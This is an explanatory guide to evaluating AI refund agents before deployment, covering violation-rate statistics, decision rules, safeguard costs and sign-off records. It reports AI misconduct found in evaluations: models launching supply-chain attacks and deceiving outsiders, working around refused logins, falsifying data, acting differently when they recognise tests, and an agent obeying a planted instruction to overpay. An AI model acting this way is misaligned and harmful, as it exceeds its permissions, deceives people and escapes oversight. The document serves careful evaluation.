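A's violation rate is above the retailer's limit of 1%, while B's and C's are below it. But the results do not show that C is safer than B. If both had the same true rate, B would commit all three of their violations one time in eight by chance. The evidence that A is less safe than B is stronger. If they were equally safe, A would commit at least 12 of their 15 violations less than 2% of the time.

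More runs would help, and they need not be expensive. To show a rate below 0.1%, C would have to complete about 3,000 runs without a violation, which would cost about $2,700 and take 75 hours if done one after another. Grading may well cost more. The retailer's criteria already fix the number of runs. Deciding when to stop during testing is sound only if the decision does not depend on whether the candidate is passing. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. An evaluator who instead stops as soon as a favoured candidate's violation rate falls below 1% will pass too many bad agents, because each extra look at the results gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

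The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests contained planted instructions. C had no violations among those, but with 200 runs its upper bound for them is 1.5%. A retailer that worries mainly about fraud needs more fraudulent requests in the test and a separate bound for them.

### Why the best result is probably too good

Suppose that agent B's supplier prepares ten variants with slightly different instructions, each with a true violation rate of 1%. The supplier tests each variant in 300 runs and offers the retailer one that had no violations. The chance that any single variant has no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance that at least one of the ten has none is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The supplier could then show the retailer an accurate record of 300 clean runs by an agent no safer than the other nine.

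The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because people are more likely to choose an option whose errors happened to raise its estimate. If three agents have the same true score, and each is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is one point, the highest measurement will on average be about 0.85 points too high. The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors, so it is worst when a company tries many variants in short tests.

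Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a sceptical estimate for every option and adjusting it only as far as the test's precision justifies. When new tests are easy to run, a retest is a simpler remedy. The evaluator runs the finalist on requests that weren't used to choose it, and judges it on those results alone. The lucky variant with a true rate of 1% then has only a 5% chance of another 300 clean runs, and almost no chance of 1,000.

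A retest can also reject a good agent by bad luck. With 1,000 new runs, a candidate stays below a bound of 1% if it has at most four violations. If B's true rate is 0.3%, it will have five or more violations and fail about 18% of the time. With 3,000 runs, the limit rises to 20 violations, and B would almost certainly pass. It makes sense to settle the size of the retest before it starts, since a second retest after a failure would bring back the problem the first was meant to solve.

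The new requests must also be new to the developer. OpenAI built some of its tests only after it finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have learned them. In one of these tests, OpenAI checked whether a model looked for a way around a barrier it met while working, such as a refused login. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This drop is better evidence of a general improvement than a similar drop on cases from training would be.

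### A comparison of two real models

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which compared how often OpenAI's models, when given a difficult security task, attacked people and software outside that task. At the most serious stage, the model tried to insert harmful code into software that outsiders maintain, sometimes after deceiving them about who it was. GPT-6 Astra reached this stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never reached it.

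The comparison follows much of the procedure above. Souly and colleagues used 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Other language models simulated all the tools, so the tested models could not reach any real system. In each scenario, the model's earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. The researchers turned off OpenAI's protective filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The difference between the two models is too large to be luck, even if each scenario is counted only once. A weakness of the study is that the researchers defined the stages of an attack after seeing the logs.

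The figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release. Souly and colleagues name that model, and OpenAI had already included earlier AISI results in its document on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Press accounts differ about which model AISI tested, and The Citizen, a South African newspaper, names "Astra 6.1", a later model whose release OpenAI cancelled.

The behaviour was less common in those earlier results, appearing in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Souly and colleagues had since made the simulation more realistic, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers also tested a change to the instructions. For the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in Astra in early testing, they added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A retailer could easily create a difference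 of this size by wording its instructions more clearly for one supplier than for another.

In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, and each time the test software sent an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked. An agent that asks first would be safer with a real supervisor who answers, but the test had none. The retailer should decide what reply its agents will get when they ask a clerk for approval, and use the same reply in the test as in real work.

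OpenAI's tests put the two models in the opposite order. In one, the models worked on extremely hard security problems, and OpenAI had planted an easier target outside the task. The usual filters were again absent, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Both this test and AISI's gave a stuck model a forbidden shortcut, yet a buyer's ranking of the models would depend on which one they read. OpenAI's shortcut lay in the test's own equipment and AISI's on the simulated internet, which may have affected the models differently. For a refund agent, OpenAI's figures on unauthorised transactions are more relevant than either test, and the retailer's own test is more relevant still.

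### When a model recognises the test

According to Souly and colleagues, the main possible limitation of their results is that a model may act differently once it detects signs of a simulation. Evaluators look for this detection in the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that it may be in a test.

OpenAI measured how often models recognise that they are being tested. It had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol repeat, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%, so the recognition that the models stated does not explain Astra's better result. But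 a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and this method would miss that.

Models are more likely to recognise a test when it is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days. Apollo also could not compare Astra's awareness with Sol's, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Most buyers probably have even less access than Apollo did.

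When a model recognises a test, its results can look too bad as well as too good. A model that believes nobody can be harmed may do things it would otherwise avoid, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of Astra's attacks. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can be wrong about what is real. During AISI's security incident in July, Mythos 5 attacked real people after calling them "personas" and reasoning that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) follows up that incident with 100 simulated scenarios.

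The retailer can make its mixture of past and invented requests harder to recognise as a test by keeping the dull requests and scattering the fraudulent ones among them at irregular intervals. It can also search the logs for remarks about testing and report the violation rate with and without those runs. The test will still differ from real use, because fraudsters will change their methods after they meet the agent and the order system will fail in ways that the copy did not. If the retailer deploys an agent, it should limit the agent to small payments at first and keep counting severe violations by the same definition, so that it can compare the first thousand live requests with the test.

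## Weighing safety against cost and speed

The retailer's tests produced no obvious winner. A was the best on success, cost and speed, but it committed 12 severe violations in 1,000 runs. C committed none but was the worst on everything else. B committed three and was between A and C on the other measures.

To choose, the retailer needs a decision rule. The table shows five, with the assumption behind each and the agent that wins.

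| Rule | How it works | What it assumes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Score each criterion, multiply by its weight, add up | Enough speed or saving can make up for any loss of safety | A or B, depending on the weights |
| Safety gate, then best value | Remove candidates that fail the gate, then compare the rest on other criteria | Some level of harm is too high for any saving, and extra safety beyond the gate is worth nothing | B with a 1% gate, C with a 0.5% gate |
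| Strict priority for safety | Take the safest; other criteria only break ties | Any gain in safety, however small, is worth any cost | C |
| Harm priced in money | Add the expected cost of violations to the running cost, and take the lowest total | Every violation has a price, and the prices add up | A if a violation costs less than about $17, C if more than about $117, otherwise B |
| List without a winner | Remove any candidate that another matches or beats on every criterion; people choose from the rest | Only that more safety, success and speed are better, and more cost is worse | None; A, B and C all stay |

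Under its criteria, the retailer applies a 1% gate and then compares the remaining agents on cost and speed, so it should choose B. But the other rules have some merit, and each shows a weakness in the gate.

### Weighted scores

Violations, cost and speed have different units, so the evaluator first converts each measure to a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. For example, B's cost of $0.55 is 70% of the way from C's $0.90 to A's $0.40, so B scores 0.70 on cost.

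| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Task success | 30% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cost | 20% | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Speed | 10% | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

B wins under the original weights, which give safety 40%. But if the retailer uses weights that look equally reasonable, 30% for safety, 30% for success, 25% for cost and 15% for speed, A wins with 0.70, against 0.64 for B and 0.30 for C. If the retailer changes only the weight of safety and keeps the other three in proportion, A wins whenever safety counts for less than about 36%, and C wins only when it counts for more than 70%. A manager who wanted A would only have to argue for lowering the weight of safety to 35%.

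The weights also set exchange rates between safety, speed and cost that are hard to see. In the table, one extra violation per 1,000 requests lowers a candidate's score by 0.033 points. Being 17 seconds faster, or about 8 cents cheaper per request, makes up the difference, which means the retailer values avoiding a violation at about $83. With the second set of weights, the value is $50. Someone who gives safety the largest weight probably doesn't expect a 17-second gain in speed to offset an extra unauthorised payment per 1,000 requests.

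*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, describes weighted scores as transparent but compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. It recommends using them only as a secondary summary, alongside the separate scores and some gates where strength elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. It also recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and testing them against plausible alternatives.

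Published agent tests often don't solve this problem. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, adds up scores for safe outcomes, awareness of risk and usefulness, and gives safe outcomes the most weight. The retailer's table also gave safety the most weight, and A still came close to winning. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test for agents that control machines such as robots, has 22 adjustable weights, none of them calibrated against evidence. It sets the weights equal by default, also reports the separate scores, and treats a ranking that changes with the weights as useful information. For the retailer, the ranking's change from B to A is a reason not to choose by the score alone.

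### How a useless candidate can change the winner

Suppose a fourth supplier enters agent D, which commits 60 violations in 1,000 runs and otherwise performs the same as C. Nobody would choose D, since C is safer. Yet with the first set of weights, adding D raises A's score from 0.60 to 0.92 and B's only from 0.65 to 0.73, so A now wins.

Adding D stretched the safety scale. Before, A's 12 violations were the worst result and scored 0, while B's three scored 0.75. Now D's 60 violations score 0, A's 12 score 0.80 and B's three score 0.95. A is only 0.15 below B on safety, and its advantages in success, cost and speed easily outweigh that gap. Safety still has a weight of 40%, but avoiding one violation now adds only a fifth as much to an agent's score as it did before.

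Even a much better D, with only 15 violations, would make A win. A supplier that understood this could enter a poor second agent to help its first, and an evaluator could unintentionally have the same effect by including an old version for comparison.

Removing D because C is better would solve this case but not the general problem. An agent with 60 violations that cost a cent less than A would stretch the scale in the same way, and no other candidate would beat it on every criterion. A better solution is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, as part of the criteria. If the retailer decides that a violation rate of 1% or more scores 0 for safety and a rate of zero scores 1, A scores 0.60 overall and B scores 0.63, regardless of which other agents are considered. If it puts the bottom of the scale at 2% instead, A wins by 0.76 to 0.69, so the ends of the scale need as much thought as the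 weights.

The problem also occurs with a different formula. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also describes a geometric score, which raises each criterion's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A very low score on one criterion pulls the product down. Since a single zero would make the product zero, the formula adds a small offset to every score and rescales it. With an offset of 0.01, the geometric scores for the original three agents are 0.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.06 for C. A's score depends heavily on the offset, rising to 0.38 when the offset is 0.1. When D enters, with the smaller offset, A wins again by 0.92 to 0.71.

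Other designs cap the weighted average. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scores into one trust score out of 100. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with no points for security and full marks for everything else would average 92. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 if security, or either of two other critical scores, is 29.9 or lower. The total can therefore jump at this threshold. An agent with full marks elsewhere would receive 30 if it scored 29.9 for security, and 94.4 if it scored 30.

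*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a smoother cap in AgentPex, a tool that checks records of agents' actions for broken instructions. In AgentPex, an agent's total can never exceed its lowest critical score. If safety were the critical score in the retailer's comparison, A's total would be 0 and B would win with either set of weights. But the cap only works if the safety score reflects how safe an agent is. Including D stretches the safety scale and raises A's safety score to 0.80, so A wins again with a total of 0.80 against B's 0.73.

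### Gates and the bar they set

A safety gate avoids these effects because it compares each candidate with a fixed standard instead of with the other candidates. Candidates B and C pass the 1% gate, while A fails it, as D would. B then beats C on success, cost and speed, so it wins however the retailer weights those three measures.

Qi and colleagues propose the same order for releasing agents. An organisation first sets hard caps on catastrophic events and violations of fixed rules, and minimum standards for how completely the logs record what the agent did. It then looks for the best success, speed and cost within those limits. For safety-critical uses, they suggest a catastrophic-event rate below 0.1% on high-risk tests as a rule of thumb. The retailer's gate is ten times looser. Even C would fail a 0.1% gate after 1,000 runs, because its upper bound is 0.3%.

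The level at which a safety gate is set can change the result. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades the maturity of software projects for building agents, using a weighted score and gates that cap the grade. The safety gate limited the grades of 20 projects, and lowering the required safety rating by one step changed 13 final grades. *AgentStripes* acknowledges that its thresholds rest on judgement and matter more than its weights. Because a gate depends on judgement, the safety reviewer who sets it should record the reasons for it.

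At the retailer, a gate of 0.5% would leave only C. B's upper bound is 0.8%, but much of that is due to the small number of runs. With 15 violations in 5,000 runs, B would have the same observed rate of 0.3%, but its bound would be 0.46% and it would pass. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% has only about a 20% chance of passing a 0.5% gate after 1,000 runs, and about a 66% chance after 5,000. The retailer should therefore choose the gate and the number of runs together. If B fails, the retailer cannot order 4,000 more runs, because its criteria forbid extra runs after a bad result.

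Public buyers also combine minimum standards with scoring. Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, an authority considers only bids that meet its stated requirements. It can then compare price and quality together, but must normally publish the weights before any bids arrive. In the 2018 *Montte* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may also set a minimum quality score and exclude bids that fall below it before considering price. US federal buyers can use "lowest price technically acceptable", in which acceptable bids compete on price alone, or a trade-off process, in which a better bid can beat a cheaper one.

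Procurement scores can be stretched in the same way as the agents' scores. A common formula awards price points by dividing the lowest price by each bidder's price. It gives A 1 point and B 0.73. If a supplier entered an agent at $0.20 per request, A would get 0.50 and B 0.36, so A's lead in price points would halve even though neither agent's price had changed. Excluding unacceptable bids before calculating price points prevents them from having this effect.

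### Strict priority for safety

Under strict priority, C wins because it has the fewest severe violations. If live requests resembled the test, choosing C over B would cost the retailer an extra $350,000 a year, but C would still win if the difference were $35 million. Some people believe that no saving can justify an extra severe violation. On that view, the retailer would also have to keep its clerks, whatever they cost, if they committed slightly fewer severe violations than C.

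The rule also lets luck affect the choice, because the test did not show that C is safer than B. The retailer could treat two agents as tied on safety unless the test clearly separates them, and would then choose B because it costs less. This version needs care when there are many candidates, because the test might clearly separate A from C but not A from B or B from C.

Another problem with strict priority for safety is that an agent that refuses every request ranks first, because it commits no violations. Nag and colleagues use a similar category, "safe by incompetence", for an agent that avoids a harmful act only because it fails to understand the task. Such an agent would also pass a safety gate, but it would then lose on task success. Strict priority is easiest to defend when a single failure would be irreversible and the candidates differ little in other ways.

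### Pricing the harm

The retailer can also put a price on each violation and treat it as a running cost:

total cost per request = running cost + (violation rate × cost of one violation)

This is the usual way to calculate an expected loss. Rabanser and colleagues build their safety score from the same two parts, multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, although they measure severity on a scale and not in money. If a violation costs h dollars, the totals on the observed rates are:

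- A: $0.40 + 0.012h
- B: $0.55 + 0.003h
- C: $0.90

Per 1,000 requests, A saves $150 compared with B but commits nine more violations, so it is cheaper overall only if each violation costs less than about $17. B is cheaper than C only if each violation costs less than about $117. If a typical violation is an unauthorised refund of $60, B has the lowest total cost.

This calculation makes the tradeoff explicit, so anyone who disagrees can point to the figure they dispute. It also counts every reduction in harm, which a gate doesn't. But several of its figures are hard to know.

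The calculation above leaves out the cost of failed tasks. Suppose each one costs $5 in clerk time to fix. A fails 8% of requests, B 12% and C 16%, so this adds $0.40, $0.60 and $0.80 to their costs per request. The price at which B overtakes A rises to about $39, and the price at which C overtakes B rises to about $183.

The violation rates are also uncertain. If C never commits a violation and B's true rate is at its upper bound of 0.8%, C becomes the better choice once a violation costs about $45, rather than $117. If B and C are equally safe, C is never the better choice, whatever a violation costs. Live requests also differ from the test, because the retailer deliberately added fraud to it. If violations were ten times rarer in real use, every break-even price in the original calculation would rise tenfold, and A would be the cheapest until a violation cost about $167. Pricing violations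 therefore requires a realistic estimate of how often they will happen in real use, whereas a gate requires only a judgement about what test result is acceptable.

Rare, severe violations can account for most of the average cost of a violation. Suppose 99 violations in 100 are $60 refunds, and the hundredth discloses a customer's data and costs $10,000 in investigation, notices and compensation. The average is then about $159, which makes C the better choice. B's three violations would probably have included no such case, so the retailer could easily have priced them all at $60. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated customer-service test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and most violations were of low or moderate severity, but they warn that even infrequent severe ones have outsized costs.

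Much of the harm also falls on people outside the firm. If the agent sends a customer's refund to someone else, the retailer may pay it again, but the customer loses time and may miss a bill payment. A disclosed address can put someone in danger. A retailer that counts only its own losses will choose a less safe agent than if it also counted its customers' losses. It can estimate those losses, but it then has to decide what someone's safety is worth, and it may not be well placed to do that. Anyone who wants A also has an interest in a price below $17, so the retailer should set the price before testing, as it does with the gate.

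### The case for and against gates

The usual argument for a gate is that a company should not trade severe harm to its customers for speed or savings. The company gets most of the savings, while the customer bears much of the harm and has not agreed to the trade. A gate also makes decisions harder to manipulate, because a manager cannot get A selected by finding another weakness in C or arguing for slightly different weights.

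The gate still involves a trade between safety and cost, since the retailer chose 1% over 0.1% partly to save on testing. But the company makes that trade once, before it has a favourite, and applies the decision to every candidate.

A more serious objection is that a gate rejects an agent that narrowly misses the limit just as it rejects one that misses by a wide margin. In 1,000 runs, an agent with four violations passes the retailer's gate, while one with five fails, as would one with 500. The difference between four and five is mostly luck. Adding gates makes it more likely that a good agent will fail one by chance. If each of five gates wrongly rejected a good agent 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, together they would reject it about 23% of the time.

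*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release process meant to solve this for a company's marketing assistant. A new version has to meet five pass marks, including success on 95% of safety tests. If it narrowly misses one, engineers examine it before anyone decides. If any score is below 70% of its pass mark, the process rejects the version immediately. This makes the definition of a near miss very wide, because the safety cutoff is 66.5% and a version that fails 30% of its safety tests gets the same human examination as one that fails 6%. Over 38 test runs, the process rejected only two versions, both because too few of their answers cited sources, so the study provides little evidence about whether the safety cutoff is in the right place.

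The retailer could use a narrower band. Its criteria might state that any agent with an upper bound between 1% and 1.5% gets one retest on 3,000 new requests, and that only the retest result counts. Agent A, at 1.9%, would still be rejected. The band would create a new cutoff at 1.5%, but agents near it would have a worse record than agents near the old one, so a wrong rejection would be less likely. The retailer has to include the band in the criteria from the start.

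Under a gate, safety beyond the threshold also has no effect on the choice. Suppose C cost $0.56 per request, a cent more than B, and took the same time. The retailer's rule would still select B because it is cheaper. Yet at the observed rates, C would commit 3,000 fewer violations a year than B for an extra $10,000, or about $3.33 per violation avoided, which almost anybody would pay to prevent an unauthorised payment.

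Combining the gate with a price per violation answers this objection. The retailer first removes every agent that fails the 1% gate, then chooses the one with the lowest total cost, including the expected cost of its violations. In the case just described, this rule selects C if a violation costs more than $3.33. At C's real price of $0.90, it selects B if a violation costs less than about $117 and C if it costs more. A remains excluded even if somebody argues that a violation costs only $10.

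Combining the gate and the price is probably the best of the five rules for a company like the retailer. The gate limits the damage a badly set price can do, and the price stops the company from treating every agent that passes as equally safe. The company still has to make two judgements instead of one, and the price will be weakest for the rare disasters that matter most. The retailer can partly deal with those by giving them their own gate, such as a separate test and limit for data disclosure.

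### Leaving the choice to people

The least demanding rule removes only dominated candidates. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. C dominates D, so the rule removes D. It keeps A, B and C, since A is the cheapest, C is the safest, and B is safer than A and cheaper than C. With a dozen measures, the rule may remove no candidates.

The list leaves executives to decide whether avoiding more violations is worth the extra money. If live requests resembled the test, B would cost $150,000 a year more than A and avoid about 9,000 violations. C would cost another $350,000 and avoid about 3,000 more. Executives may find these figures easier to discuss than weights, but they would be choosing after seeing the results, when people tend to adjust their priorities to suit the candidate they favour. The list works better for presenting candidates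 that have passed a gate than for replacing the gate.

Reviewers may also disagree about which option is acceptable. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find an option, or a mixture of options, that every reviewer accepts when reviewers say only yes or no. A mixture might send 90% of requests to a fast but riskier system and 10% to a safer one. Each reviewer has a private score for every option and accepts a mixture only if its average score reaches that reviewer's minimum.

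The method starts by proposing a mixture. A reviewer who rejects it answers questions about further mixtures, which move gradually from an option they reject to one they accept, until their answer changes. A few such points of change determine exactly which mixtures the reviewer would accept. The next proposal respects every limit found so far, and the process repeats until everybody accepts or no mixture can satisfy all the limits. There is no need to find the limits of a reviewer who doesn't object. Even so, Choo and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of reviewers.

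In one of their examples, each of three options is unacceptable to one of three reviewers, but all three reviewers accept a mixture of the options at 25%, 60% and 15%. The retailer could face a similar disagreement if the safety reviewer accepts at most two violations per 1,000 requests and the head of customer service accepts at most $0.70 per request. B exceeds the safety limit, and C exceeds the cost limit. Sending 60% of requests to B and 40% to C would satisfy both reviewers, with 1.8 violations per 1,000 requests and a cost of $0.69 per request at the observed rates.

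The method assumes that reviewers care only about averages. If they don't, the mixture may not be acceptable. A safety reviewer might reasonably object that six in ten customers would still face B's violation rate. The retailer could partly address this objection by sending large refunds to C and small ones to B instead of assigning them at random, but it would have to test that arrangement as a new candidate.

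The method is also useful when it finds no solution. If no mixture satisfies everyone, more meetings about the same agents will help only if somebody changes their limit. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options, for example by adding safeguards. The retailer might lower the amount that B can pay without a clerk and test B again.

### What safeguards cost

Adding safeguards costs money and takes time, and companies rarely publish the amounts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) is an exception. A month before it was published, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that involve tools, for its models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity as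 it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the figure does not mean that safety adds 20% to the company's costs. A spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it. A buyer that wants similar monitoring of its own agent would have to pay for it separately.

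Delay may cost a developer more than the computing does. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but gave no sum. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said that investigating the Hugging Face incident probably took between $4 million and $15 million of computing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that its safety requirements slow the release of models. Developers also have to consider rivals that do not accept such delays, and some developers' policies let them relax safeguards when a rival does.

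Simple safeguards for a refund agent can be far cheaper. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested a language model that reviewed incoming requests for safety, at a cost of $72 per million requests when processed in batches. At its volume, the retailer would pay $72 a year, compared with about $550,000 to run B. The delay matters more than the cost, because the review took several seconds. Adding a smaller model to approve clearly harmless requests first could release between 34% and 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds, though it reduced the cost by only 4.3%. Reviewing every step an agent takes would cost more than reviewing the request, because there is much more to read.

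A safeguard can make an agent less useful by blocking legitimate actions, though not always, and the effect can differ between models doing the same tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a program that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks on each tool call. On banking tasks, the checks reduced successful attacks to zero. They also lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 8.3 percentage points for an agent built on Google's Gemma model, and by 2.1 points, from 37.5% to 35.4%, for one built on Meta's Llama. In another test, the checks raised the single-attempt success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%.

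The retailer can assess a safeguard like any other option, by calculating how much it would pay for each violation avoided. Suppose monitoring raised B's cost by 20%, from $0.55 to $0.66 per request, and halved its violations from three to 1.5 per 1,000. The retailer would pay an extra $110 per 1,000 requests to avoid 1.5 violations, or about $73 each. That would be worthwhile at an average price of $159 per violation, but not at $60. At $159, monitored B would cost about $0.90 per request in total, almost the same as C, so the choice would depend on factors outside that total, such as C's slower replies and lower success rate. The retailer would also have to test whether monitoring halves B's violations.

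## Organising the review and the signature

Agent B wins under the retailer's criteria. It passed the 1% gate, and it is cheaper and faster than C. The result still needs a review, because applying the decision rule doesn't involve checking the test results or looking beyond the criteria. Someone has to check that the evaluator followed the plan and look for dangers that nobody wrote down in advance. An executive then has to accept or refuse the residual risk.

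At the retailer, the evaluator assembles an evidence file, and the reviewers rate it separately in writing. They then meet to discuss where their ratings differ. The safety reviewer writes a recommendation, a named executive decides, and a short record shows what the executive approved and why.

### The evidence file

The file starts by recording the exact configuration the evaluator tested, as the World Economic Forum recommends. It then lists the written criteria and their amendments, followed by the results of all three agents on every criterion.

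The file also contains the complete log of each severe violation. B committed three in 1,000 runs. In two of them, it refunded an order that a clerk had already refunded. In the third, it followed a planted instruction and paid $640 for a $64 order. All three count equally toward the 0.3% rate, but a reviewer who reads the logs will worry much more about the third.

Another page describes the limits of the tests, such as the kinds of fraud the evaluator did not try and any signs that an agent recognised the test. Anyone who worked on the tests and disagrees with the conclusions can add an objection in their own words. The evaluator may answer the objection but not edit it.

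A file can be persuasive because its writers left out whatever did not fit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this "pathological coherence". It suggests that reviewers ask whether the writers excluded awkward facts or glossed over an expert's dissent, and whether the argument holds only because they drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Language models add to the danger because they can produce a fluent safety document that nobody at the company understands. An agent already working inside the company might also influence the documents used to judge it. The retailer should therefore have a person write the account of B's failures from the logs, without relying on B's own explanations.

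### Ratings before discussion

If the reviewers begin by talking, the first confident opinion can shape all the others. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a remedy in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Before a company considers an acquisition, for example, it lists a few important topics, such as hidden liabilities. People then rate how strongly the evidence on each topic supports or counts against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. Nobody discusses the deal as a whole until everyone can see all the ratings, unless a fact emerges that would end the discussion anyway.

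The method comes from job interviews. In 1956, Kahneman found that Israeli army interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted later performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Dozens of later hiring studies found that structured interviews led to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

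The evidence for using the method on company strategy is much thinner. The article describes one unnamed venture capital firm, whose members said the method saved time and had improved several investments. Measuring its effects there would take years. Deployment reviews probably resemble investment decisions more than interviews, because a company conducts fewer of them and learns the outcome slowly. But separate ratings take little effort and show disagreements that a discussion might hide.

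At the retailer, three people rate the evidence for B from 0 (strongly against deployment) to 10 (strongly in favour):

| Topic | Safety reviewer | Head of customer service | Payments engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Disclosure of customer data | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Monitoring and ability to stop B | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the topics explicit weights, because executives dislike a formula that leaves no room for intuition. The retailer did set weights for cost and speed, but it applied them in the rule it has already used to choose among A, B and C. In their overall judgement, the reviewers decide only whether to accept the winner, and they cannot bring back A, which failed the gate.

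### The meeting and the recommendation

The reviewers' ratings for monitoring are close, so they can cover it quickly, but they need to discuss customer data. The head of customer service gave a 9 because B disclosed none in 1,000 runs, but the safety reviewer gave a 3 because that result is compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to 0.3%.

The retailer plans to send B up to 50,000 requests in its first three months. At a rate of 0.3%, B would disclose data about 150 times, costing $1.5 million at the earlier estimate of $10,000 per disclosure. At 0.8%, the upper bound for all severe violations, B could make about 390 unauthorised payments, which would cost at most $39,000 if the retailer limited each to $100. Nobody expects either result, but the test leaves open a much larger loss from disclosures than from unauthorised payments.

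The payments engineer suggests restricting the order look-up to the logged-in customer's own orders, which would prevent such disclosures. The reviewers also agree that B should pay at most $100 without a clerk, a limit that would have stopped the $640 payment. Both changes alter B's permissions, so they create a new candidate. The retailer tests this version on 3,000 new requests, and this test also serves as the retest of the winner. B commits nine severe violations, all duplicate refunds below the limit, so the upper bound on its rate of severe violations is about 0.5%.

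The safety reviewer then writes a one-page recommendation that includes the best argument against it. The executive who signs does not attend the meeting, because people tend to adjust their views to those of a superior in the room. The executive reads both the recommendation and the file, questions the reviewers, and can approve, refuse or send the file back for more work.

### The approval record

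The World Economic Forum proposes a standard record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its working environment, its powers, the technical controls, the test evidence, monitoring and changes, and the sign-offs with their review dates. The Forum developed the record through workshops and interviews, and gives no data on whether companies that use it have fewer failures. The retailer's version could fit on one page:

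| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve agent B for refund requests from 20 April |
| Configuration | The model version, instructions, tools and permissions used in the retest |
| B may do alone | Look up the logged-in customer's orders; refund up to $100 to the card that paid |
| A clerk must do | Any refund above $100 |
| Evidence | 9 severe violations in 3,000 runs; upper bound about 0.5% |
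| Residual risk | At that bound, about 260 unauthorised payments in 50,000 requests, costing up to $26,000, plus the trouble they cause customers |
| Dissent | The payments engineer wanted a $50 limit; the executive refused because a typical refund is $60 |
| Conditions | Payments wait 24 hours; staff check the first 1,000 requests; the withdrawal triggers apply |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name, who runs B and can pause it |
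| Signed | A named executive, 20 April |
| Expiry | 20 July or 50,000 requests, whichever comes first |

The residual-risk entry contains a figure for the executive to accept and a later reviewer to check. If B makes 600 unauthorised payments by July, the company can find out which part of the evidence was misleading.

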